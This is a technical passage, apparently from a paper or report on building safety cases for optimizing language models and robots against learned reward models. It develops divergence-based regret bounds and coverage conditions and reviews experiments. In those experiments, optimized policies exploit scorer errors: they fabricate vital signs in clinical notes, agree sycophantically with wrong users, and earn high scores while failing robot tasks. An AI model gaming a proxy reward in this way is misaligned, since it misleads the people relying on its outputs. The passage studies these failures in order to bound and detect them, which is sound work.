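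Another way to establish a floor is to test the finished policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) splits the data in two, uses one part to choose a candidate model, and uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's expected harmfulness. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". A training procedure that can return no model seems well suited to a safety case, because the developer doesn't have to decide under deadline pressure whether a near miss counts.

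Regret against the other two comparators mainly measures usefulness. A system that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has large regret against the optimum but may still be safe.

A premise that requires optimal performance can also be impossible to support. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on regret that applies to every method of selecting outputs. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.10 and the comparator's outputs are, on average, 100 times as likely under the comparator as under the reference policy. Then, for any selection method, there is a case consistent with these limits in which regret against the comparator is at least a quarter of the reward scale. The safety case would fail because the developer could not promise optimal performance, even though the case may not need it.

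A training algorithm can sometimes provide both kinds of guarantee. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm that competes with every comparator at once, with a guarantee that weakens as the comparator's outputs move away from those of the reference policy. The trained policy then performs nearly as well as the best well-covered policy and never much worse than the reference policy. The safety case needs the guarantee relative to the reference policy, while the guarantee relative to the best well-covered policy is a reason to build the system.

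### The central inequality

Write $e = \hat r - r^*$ for the reward model's error and $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the density ratio. Let $\Delta$ be the optimized policy's gain in expected true reward over the reference policy, and $\hat\Delta$ its gain in expected score. The two gains differ by the change in average error:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big]$$

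The last step uses two facts. An average over the optimized policy equals an average over the reference policy with each output weighted by $w$. And subtracting the mean error $\bar e$ changes nothing, because $w-1$ averages to zero under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(e-\bar e)^2]} \;=\; \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

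The first root is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and the second is the error spread. Rearranging gives the inequality on which the rest depends:

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat\Delta - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

True gain is at least the score gain minus a penalty that grows with both the size of the errors and the distance moved. Regret against the reference policy is $-\Delta$, so it is at most $\sigma\sqrt{c}-\hat\Delta$. If the score has not fallen, regret is at most $\sigma\sqrt{c}$, which gives the 0.10 in the premise for three draws. The developer can make a stronger claim by measuring the score gain, which is easy because it needs no human judgment. In the example, best-of-3 raises the expected score by 0.12, so the developer can claim a true gain of at least 0.02 instead of permitting a loss of up to 0.10.

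With many prompts, the averages are also taken over $D$. Both policies are evaluated on the same prompts, so the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores cancels. The developer can measure the error's variance within each prompt, average these variances over prompts, and take the square root. The developer can also average the divergence over prompts.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove this inequality for robots that plan by searching against a learned reward, but the proof doesn't depend on robots. The inequality sharpens an earlier bound that Huang, Block and colleagues use, replacing the root-mean-square error with the error spread. In the example, when the policy has not moved, the earlier bound still allows for an error of 0.10, whereas the penalty $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is zero.

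Two small changes to the reference policy show how the inequality behaves:

| Change | Score gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10 percentage points from A to B | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Move 1 percentage point from A to C | 0.005 | 0.010 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

The inequality is loose for the move to B but almost exact for the move to C. Equality holds when the reward model overrates each output in proportion to its extra weight $w-1$, and here only C is overrated and only C becomes much more likely. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) states the general result that the chi-squared divergence between two distributions is the largest value, over all functions, of the squared difference in the function's mean divided by its variance under the reference distribution. A developer who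 knows only the error spread therefore cannot justify a smaller penalty. The worst case is also plausible, since optimization favors overrated outputs.

Knowing more does help. If the developer knows the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward over the reference policy's outputs, Liu, Sun and Zheng's theorem gives

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \rho z - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}$$

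where $\sigma_{r^*}$ is the spread of the true reward and $z$ is the score gain divided by the score spread. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.79. The guaranteed gain from moving ten points to B more than doubles, from 0.009 to 0.020. An earlier bound that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from the same correlation gives 0.015.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a bound that needs only the range of the error, not its spread $\sigma$. If all errors lie in an interval of width $M$, the penalty is at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For the move to B, with errors between 0 and 1, that penalty is 0.10, which is about five times the penalty based on $\sigma$ and exceeds the score gain of 0.03. The bound is a reasonable fallback for a developer who trusts no estimate of $\sigma$, but it will seldom certify an improvement.

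### When no gain can be guaranteed

Cauchy–Schwarz also limits the score gain, to the score spread $\sigma_{\hat r}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Whatever the policy, then, the gain that a developer can guarantee is at most

$$(\sigma_{\hat r} - \sigma)\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Once the error spread reaches the score spread, this is never positive, and Bakshi and Bose conclude that no policy can then guarantee a gain over the reference policy. If the errors vary as much as the scores, the scores could consist entirely of error, with every output equally good. They also prove that some policy always guarantees a gain when the error spread is smaller than the score spread.

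The running example has a score spread of 0.15 and an error spread of 0.10, so it is below the threshold. Its guaranteed gain is at most 0.05 per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Bakshi and Bose also derive the policy with the largest guarantee. It drops outputs that score below a cutoff and makes the others more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it. In the example, it drops A and outputs B 95% of the time and C 5%. The guaranteed gain is 0.063 and the actual gain is about 0.15. Best-of-N is a cruder rule, and its guarantee disappears with enough draws.

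The threshold rules out a guaranteed gain, but the loss can still be bounded. With an error spread of 0.20, a divergence of 0.25 still limits regret to 0.10, provided the score has not fallen. A safety case may be able to use that bound, although the developer would have less reason to optimize.

The threshold also depends on units. Suppose the true reward is twice the score. The reward model then orders every output correctly, but its error varies as much as its score does, so under the rule we could not claim any gain. Bakshi and Bose deal with this by using a least-squares fit to convert the true reward into the scorer's units. The condition for a guaranteed gain is then that the score and true reward correlate positively over the reference policy's outputs. This condition does not guarantee the size of the gain. A premise that gives a number for $\varepsilon$ needs a true reward with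 fixed units, such as the share of correct answers.

### Averages, single prompts and confidence

The policy with the best guarantee in the example gives the wrong answer, C, five times as often as the reference policy. Its average is higher because it replaces A with B. This is worthwhile if C is merely unhelpful, but if C is dangerous, the developer needs a premise about something other than the average.

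Averages over prompts hide losses in the same way. Suppose a policy scores 0.12 higher than the reference policy on 95% of prompts and 0.28 lower on the other 5%. Its average regret against the reference policy is −0.10, even though users who send prompts in that 5% get much worse answers than before.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in statistical prediction. A doctor's predicted ranges for a treatment's effect can be right for 95% of patients overall and for none under the age of 25. A 95% guarantee for every patient would be better, but without assumptions about the population, any method that provides one for a continuous trait must give ranges of infinite average length. Even guaranteeing 95% for every subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients is essentially no easier than guaranteeing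 99.5% overall.

Huang, Block and colleagues state their regret bounds for one prompt at a time, and the central inequality also holds for any single prompt. But to apply it to a single prompt, the developer has to measure the error spread for that prompt by judging many answers to it, and nobody can do this for every prompt a user might send. A workable compromise is to choose groups of prompts in advance, such as medical questions or requests to run code, and state a separate premise for each group, with its own $\sigma$ and $c$.

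No policy can beat the best answer to a prompt, so regret against the unrestricted optimum is never negative, and gains on some prompts cannot offset losses on others. If average regret against the optimum is 0.01, at most 2% of prompts can have regret above 0.5. The same average against the reference policy does not imply this limit.

Developers can also bound the tail directly. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives high-probability upper bounds on the loss at a chosen quantile and on the average loss over, for example, the worst 15% of cases. These bounds suit rare bad outputs better than a bound on the mean does, but they require losses measured on the deployed system's outputs rather than the reference policy's.

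The confidence level $1-\delta$ describes the chance that the developer's samples were not misleading. "Regret is at most 0.10 with 95% confidence" does not mean that 95% of answers or prompts have regret below 0.10.

### Repairing defective wordings

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) lists overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as typical defeaters. Common statements about reward models have all three problems, and most can be repaired by filling in the slots they leave empty.

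| Wording | Defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Optimization never makes the system worse." | Too strict: one misordered pair of policies defeats it | State the full premise, with a value for $\varepsilon$ |
| "The reward model is accurate." | Names no distribution and ignores the size of errors | "On the reference policy's answers to prompts from $D$, the error spread is at most 0.10." |
| "The policy stays close to the reference." | Names no measure and no limit | "The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' complete outputs is at most 1." |
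| "The average harm score is below the threshold." | Limits the score, not the harm | "Expected harm is at most the reference policy's measured harm, plus the change in harm score, plus $\sigma\sqrt{c}$." |

In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, held-out accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.97 while harder search cut true return by up to 76%. The accuracy claim is still probably the most tempting, because the figure is already in the training logs. The repaired version covers only the reference policy's outputs, and it implies nothing about the optimized policy without the limit on divergence.

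When a system takes many steps, its policy can stay close to the base policy at each step and still lead to very different outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step the policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so the probabilities of its actions stayed close, but the effects added up and the patients' glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that limits on almost any measure of action-by-action divergence cannot, in general, give a lower bound on true reward. For an agent, the developer therefore has to compare the situations that the two policies reach as well as the actions they take in each. The problem doesn't arise for a model that gives one complete answer to each prompt.

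The bound applies only to a measured change in behavior. Counting changes to the system is no substitute for that measurement either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes this point about instructions. Editing only three lines of a prompt can change behavior completely.

The harm-score wording is common in research on safer training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the standard form, in which training maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping the expected output of a cost model at or below a fixed threshold. The cost model is also learned from data, so the policy can exploit its errors just as it exploits a reward model's. The repair is to apply the central inequality to the cost model, with $\sigma$ now the spread of the cost model's errors.

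By the standard of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the case remains incomplete until the developer has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The repaired wordings make that work more specific, but the error spread and the divergence must also refer to the same reference policy and prompts, and the error spread and the score gain must use the same units. A developer who measures errors on last month's user traffic and divergence on a public benchmark may not be able to derive a bound from the two results, even if both are correct.

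## Conditioning on distribution coverage

A reward model's error figure depends on which outputs the developer checks. In the three-output example, the model's only mistake is to give C, the polished wrong answer, a score of 1.0 when C is worth 0. The more often C appears among the checked outputs, the worse that mistake looks.

| Outputs checked | Share that are C | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
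| Demonstrations containing only A and B | 0% | 0 |
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.10 |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 0.39 |
| Best-of-256 | 92% | 0.96 |

All four rows use the same reward model. "Its error is at most 0.10" is true for the first two distributions and false for the other two, so the premise has to specify the distribution, $Q$. Coverage is how well $Q$ includes what the optimized policy produces. Without a claim about coverage, an error measured on $Q$ can't support any conclusion about the optimized policy.

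### Prompts and outputs

Users may send different prompts from the ones labellers saw, and the optimized policy may also answer familiar prompts in unfamiliar ways. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate these two problems. They bound the gap between a policy's expected score and its expected true reward by a product:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J^*(\pi)| \;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}} \cdot C_{\text{output}} \cdot e_{\text{rms}}$$

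Here $e_{\text{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square error on the labelled data. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the root mean square, over the labelled prompts, of the ratio of each prompt's frequency among users to its frequency in the labelled data. $C_{\text{output}}$ is the same calculation for answers, using the density ratio between the optimized and reference policies on the prompt that gives the largest result.

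Suppose medical questions make up 2% of the labelled prompts but 20% of what users send. Then $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.63. If the chi-squared divergence is at most 1 on every prompt, $C_{\text{output}}$ is at most 1.41. An error of 0.10 on the labelled data could therefore become an average overrating of 0.23 in use.

This change in the prompt mix raises the regret premise's penalty $\sigma\sqrt{c}$ by a factor of at most 1.63 if the divergence limit holds on every prompt. If the limit holds only on average, the factor can reach 3.2, because the reward model's errors and the policy's divergence might all fall on the medical questions.

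The two kinds of mismatch also arise at different times. Training changes the outputs, while the prompts can change after release without any change to the model, for example when a hospital buys the product. If users send a kind of prompt that the labelled data does not contain, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

### Average and worst-case coverage

For outputs, there are two standard coverage coefficients. In their study of best-of-N, Huang and colleagues define the average one as the mean density ratio under the policy of interest, which is the chi-squared divergence plus one. The worst-case coefficient is the largest density ratio for any output:

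$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right], \qquad C^{\pi}_{\infty} = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

For best-of-3 in the running example, the average coefficient is 1.62 and the worst-case coefficient is 2.97. The gap can be much larger. If a policy gives one answer once in a thousand times that the reference policy gives once in a million, and otherwise matches the reference policy, its average coefficient is about 2 and its worst-case coefficient is 1,000.

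The average coefficient is enough to bound an average loss, but it bounds the probability of rare events only loosely. If the reference policy gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, a worst-case coefficient of 2.97 guarantees that the optimized policy does so at most about three times in a million, while an average coefficient of 1.62 alone would allow nearly 800.

The average coefficient also sets the floor under regret that Huang and colleagues prove for every method of selecting outputs. Given a method and a coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, their Proposition 2.3 states that there is a true reward, a reward model with root-mean-square error at most $e_{\text{rms}}$ on the reference policy's outputs, and a comparator with average coefficient at most $C$, for which

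$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \tfrac14\sqrt{C\, e_{\text{rms}}^2}$$

A small example shows why no method can guarantee low regret from a small average error alone. Suppose the reference policy gives a rare kind of answer 1% of the time and the reward model scores every answer 0.5. Ordinary answers are worth 0.5, but the rare ones are either all worth 1 or all worth 0. The root-mean-square error is 0.05 in both cases. The scores and probabilities are also the same, so any method that uses only these must choose the rare answers with the same probability $p$ in both cases. If the rare answers are worth 1, regret against always giving them is $0.5(1-p)$. If they are worth 0, regret against always giving ordinary answers is $0.5p$. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these regrets is 0.25 or more.

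More computation doesn't help here, and a better algorithm would gain little, because Huang and colleagues already give one whose regret matches the floor up to a constant factor. The floor doesn't affect a premise that uses the reference policy as comparator, because a developer can always get zero regret against that policy by not optimizing. But anyone who wants the benefit of the rare answers has to find out how good they are, which in this case would take one label.

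### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Bakshi and Bose tested how well accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts what happens under optimization. Their simulated robots plan by search. At each step, a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behavior and serves as the reference policy, proposes a plan, and the planner draws 256 candidate plans around it. A learned scorer rates the candidates, and the robot carries out the first action of their weighted average. Harder search puts more weight on the top-scoring plans.

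The scorers learned from pairs of recorded clips. Crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs for each of two walking robots, agreeing with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the cheetah and 64% for the hopper. For a robot arm, the labels came either from a simulated labeller that was right 86–88% of the time or from Bakshi and Bose, who compared clips without knowing the true ranking. One of them labelled 300 pairs for the drawer task and, excluding undecided pairs, agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time.

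| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 |
| Open a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 |
| Slide a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 |

The numbers are true returns. Held-out accuracy never fell below 0.75, and the scorer with the highest accuracy, 0.97, did worst. Under hard search with that scorer, the robot's return was 76% lower than the cloned policy's, and it failed to open the drawer in any of 20 runs. The scorer caused the failure, since hard search with the true reward raised the drawer return to 1,090.

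The trouble seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the person could not decide. When Bakshi and Bose put every pair in its true order, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they put only the decided pairs in true order, it never did. A planner choosing among 256 similar plans needs the close comparisons that a person skips, and accuracy on decided pairs does not measure those.

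Checking the scorer on the planner's own candidates was much more informative than checking it on held-out data. The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper scorer had a per-step correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the candidates. Held-out checks can therefore mislead in either direction. Disagreement among five scorers was no substitute for checking the candidates. It understated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share errors.

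Bakshi and Bose turned this into a rule for setting search strength. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's candidates, and $c$ is the share that the scorer puts in the same order. If scores and returns are roughly Gaussian, their correlation is $\hat\rho = \sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$, and the error spread is $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the score spread. If the scorer gets 75 pairs right, its estimated error spread is 0.71 times its score spread, and the rule permits some search. If it gets 50 or fewer right, the rule permits none. With pairs ranked by true return, the rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return, whereas hard search with the same scorers failed in 2 of 10 and 4 of 10 runs. With the human-label scorer, the rule permitted no search.

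The rule was the safest one tested, but running the cloned policy would have been better on both tasks. The rule also missed gains on a window-opening task where even hard search helped. The experiments used small networks in simulation, with 10 runs in most conditions, and the size of the losses may not carry over to language models.

Evidence from language models points the same way. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy on its comparisons predicts best-of-N results well. For reinforcement learning, it found that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results, because they also depend on the training setup. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tested versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm to training. These versions usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

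Averages can also hide a whole type of failure. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot reward model that accounts for the task but not for which object the instruction names, so the robot can earn a high reward for making the right movement on the wrong object. Neither overall accuracy nor the trained robot's success rate shows whether the robot has learned to do this. The paper recommends testing the reward model on such failures alongside other attempts by the policy it will train.

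*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, in an idealized model, that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect gradient training. The probability cutoff falls exponentially with training time. For an error of size 1, output features of length 1, and a tolerated shift of 5% of the policy's probability, the misscored outputs must start with a probability below about 4.5 in a million if training lasts one unit of time, and below 2 in ten billion if it lasts two. The theorem could justify ignoring very rare errors in a short run, but it doesn't cover C, which starts at one in a hundred, or best-of-N, which is not gradient training.

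### Choosing which outputs to label

Expert labels are expensive, so where they go matters. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who has a language model as a judge, buys expert labels for a limited number of outputs, corrects the judge, and then trains against the corrected version. They treat training as exact maximization of reward minus a KL penalty, with strength $\beta$ (the inverse of the penalty coefficient $\tau$). Write $J_\beta$ for expected true reward minus that penalty, $\pi^*$ for the policy that training on the true reward would give, and $\hat\pi$ for the one that the corrected judge gives. Their Theorem 1 states that

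$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Lambda\,\sigma_Q^2$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ is the corrected judge's error spread on the labelled distribution $Q$. The coverage factor $\Lambda$ is a worst-case density ratio measured against $Q$ instead of the reference policy. It is the largest such ratio over all policies that training would produce from blends of the corrected and true rewards.

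In the proof, the regret equals the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ divided by $\beta$. That divergence is an integral of the error's variance along the path of blends, and under any policy on the path, the variance is at most $\Lambda$ times the variance on $Q$.

The theorem is about the best penalized policy, but it also gives a guarantee relative to the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty and cannot score higher than $\pi^*$ on $J_\beta$, so the expected true reward of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\frac{\beta}{2}\Lambda\sigma_Q^2$ below the reference policy's. With $\beta = 2$, $\Lambda = 10$ and an error spread of 0.10, this maximum shortfall is 0.10. Halving the error spread would reduce it to 0.025.

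$\Lambda$ depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the original judge. They then choose the $Q$ with the smallest worst-case factor and call it the envelope. The envelope gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward within that distance could give it. In practice, this means sampling from a policy already trained against the original judge, with extra weight on the outputs that policy rarely produces.

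They say the assumption "typically cannot be verified". This is a serious gap in a safety case, because the assumption limits how wrong the judge can be on the outputs that optimization favors, which is close to what the developer set out to show. Envelope sampling is therefore easier to defend as a way of finding errors than as proof that none are left.

It can be a very efficient way of finding them. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a model with one good output, worth 0, and $K$ bad outputs, each worth −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a score of $\gamma > 0$. The reference policy produces a bad output only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. A label corrects the judge on that exact output and nowhere else, so the developer has to find all the bad outputs. Take $K = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a 5% chance of error. Their Theorem 6 then gives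 these figures:

| Where the labelled outputs come from | Number of labels | Result, with at least 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Up to about 71,000 | At least 12 bad outputs remain uncorrected |
| Envelope | About 1,540 | All 100 bad outputs corrected |
| Any distribution | Up to 71 | At least 12 bad outputs remain uncorrected |

The first row comes from $\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{K}{8\ln(1/\delta)}$ with $\delta = 0.05$, and the second from $2(K+1)\ln(K/\delta)$. If a dozen of the 100 bad outputs are left uncorrected, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta$ about 6.9, the trained policy gives a bad output at least 11% of the time, up from 0.1% before training. If all 100 are corrected, the rate is one in a million.

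A real judge generalizes from its labels, so a developer may need far fewer. But nobody knows $K$ for a real system, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop labeling. Harmless rare outputs also use up labels, since the envelope cannot distinguish them from harmful ones in advance. In simulations with four bad outputs, adding harmless ones to bring the total from 5 to 17 raised the labels needed from 16 to 64.

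Two experiments test the idea on language models. In the first, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for vital-sign readings that nobody had mentioned. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented values, and the judge gave it full marks. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, had another model use them to rewrite the judge's instructions, and trained the note-writing model against the revised judge.

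| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight from the reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The last two rows show results after 128 training updates. After 32 updates, the fabrication rate was 0.5% in both cases, so a developer who tested only an early version would have seen no reason to worry.

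The second experiment tested sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. A model answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% of the time after optimization against the uncorrected judge. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the reference policy's answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Labelling every answer at least once took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy, roughly the ratio that the simple model predicts.

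### Evidence for a coverage condition

The most direct evidence is fresh labels on the optimized policy's own outputs. In the clinical study, this worked about as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, labelling the outputs of a policy trained on the uncorrected judge left 1 note in 192 with three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the reference policy's notes. Similarly, when Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own behavior, hard search on the drawer task scored 834 instead of 504.

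One round of labels on the optimized policy's outputs can miss errors, because a policy trained on a bad judge concentrates on the judge's worst mistake. When Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated a judge that overrated four bad outputs by different amounts, these labels corrected the judge's score for the most overrated output but left most of the regret in place. Retraining would then move the policy to the next most overrated output. A developer relying on fresh labels should therefore expect to label and retrain several times, and to base the safety case on labels of the final policy's outputs.

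When the truth is easy to check, a developer can label every output. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and compared all 25,600 answers in each run with an answer key withheld from the judge. The judge's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the language model's true accuracy. This is strong evidence that the reward model remained accurate on the outputs that training produced. However, reward models are least needed for tasks like this one, which have an answer key.

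A developer who has labels on the final policy's outputs can estimate its average true reward directly, without a theorem about coverage. Labelling a thousand randomly sampled outputs on a 0-to-1 scale gives an estimate accurate to within about 0.03. For that policy on those prompts, this estimate is better than the bound, and the safety case should use it. The coverage condition is useful for policies that nobody has labelled yet, such as the next update or the same model with a larger N.

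Audits of high-scoring outputs require less human checking and focus on the outputs that optimization favors. In the three-output example, a developer could draw 10,000 outputs from the reference policy, score them all automatically and have people check the top 100. Nearly all of those would be C, whereas 100 random outputs would contain one C on average. This audit can miss errors on outputs with middling scores, but best-of-N is unlikely to select those outputs. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover, since training may lead the policy to outputs that don't appear among the 10,000.

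The audited outputs are not a random sample, so the developer must weight them by their share of the distribution when estimating the error spread. In the example, the top 1% adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. If 100 further labels on the remaining 99% turn up no mistakes, large errors could still occur in up to about 3% of those outputs, and the error spread could be nearly 0.20. A thousand clean labels would lower that limit to about 0.11. Most of the labelling cost comes from showing that large errors are rare among the ordinary outputs.

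Tests for prompt shift don't require judgments of quality. A developer can sort labelled prompts and user prompts into groups and compare the shares, as with the medical questions above, or train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the common kinds of prompt are probably well covered, but a new kind that makes up one user prompt in 10,000 would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy. The premise can explicitly exclude such prompts if the system detects them and sends them to the reference policy.

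All of these checks depend on the labeller. Bakshi and Bose repeated their calibration with human rankings of the 100 pairs. When the ranker had also labelled the scorer's training data, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, the rule barely searched and the robot succeeded in all 10. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the easy ones. This was part of the problem, and correcting for ties brought the first person's result back to 10 out of 10. But no correction can reveal a preference that the labeller and the scorer share. Such a preference makes the scorer look better than it is, whereas random labelling mistakes make the rule more cautious.

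A second labeller helps only if it would notice different things from the first. In the clinical study, one language model, standing in for physicians, both labelled the eight notes and graded the final ones. Any kind of fabrication it tends to overlook would be missing from both the labels and the reported results.

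## Conditioning on divergence from a reference policy

The spread of a reward model's errors, measured on the reference policy's outputs, supports a claim about the optimized policy only if the two policies stay close. The bounded-regret premise uses chi-squared divergence to measure closeness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalizes KL divergence instead, and a developer could also limit the maximum density ratio (the worst-case coverage coefficient). What a developer needs to know about the reward model's errors depends on which measure they use.

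### Three measures and what they require

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with a family that contains all three, the Rényi divergences:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[w^{\alpha-1}\big]$$

Here $w$ is the density ratio and $\alpha$ is the order. The formula approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, and approaches the logarithm of the maximum density ratio as $\alpha$ approaches infinity. Its value never decreases as $\alpha$ increases, so a bound on the maximum ratio implies a bound on chi-squared, which implies a bound on KL.

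A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small chi-squared divergence or maximum density ratio. In the earlier example of an answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only 0.006, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1 and the maximum density ratio is 1,000.

KL therefore needs the strongest assumption about errors. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan states that

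$$t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e-\bar e] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(t(e-\bar e))\big]$$

where $e$ is the reward model's error and $\bar e$ is its mean under the reference policy. The last term is useful only if it is finite. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$, meaning that large errors die out at least as fast as on a bell curve of width $s$, that term is at most $t^2s^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ shows that the average error rises by at most $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

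For chi-squared, a finite variance is enough, because the penalty is $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A bound on the maximum ratio requires only a finite mean error. If no output becomes more than $W$ times as likely, the worst policy samples only from the most overrated $1/W$ of the reference policy's outputs. The average error then rises by at most the mean error in that share minus the overall mean. The table applies the three bounds to best-of-3 in the three-output example.

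| Limited quantity | Value for best-of-3 | What the developer must know about the error | Bound on the rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.31 | Sub-Gaussian parameter (0.33) | 0.26 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.62 | Standard deviation (0.10) | 0.08 |
| Maximum density ratio | 2.97 | Mean error in the most overrated third (0.03) | 0.02 |

The expected score rises by 0.12 and the average error by 0.02, so the true gain is 0.10. The KL bound certifies no improvement, the chi-squared bound certifies a gain of 0.04, and the maximum-ratio bound certifies the full 0.10.

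A developer who uses best-of-N should probably condition on the maximum ratio, which cannot exceed N. After reinforcement learning, however, sampling outputs cannot rule out that some output became 1,000 times as likely. KL is the easiest of the three to estimate because it averages a logarithm, whereas a few very large ratios can dominate an estimate of chi-squared. For a trained policy, chi-squared is a compromise between KL, which is easier to estimate, and the maximum ratio, which gives a stronger bound.

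Some measures, such as total variation distance, are worse than all three. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. A limit of 0.05 lets a policy replace 5% of the reference policy's outputs with any others, including ones the reference policy never produces. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

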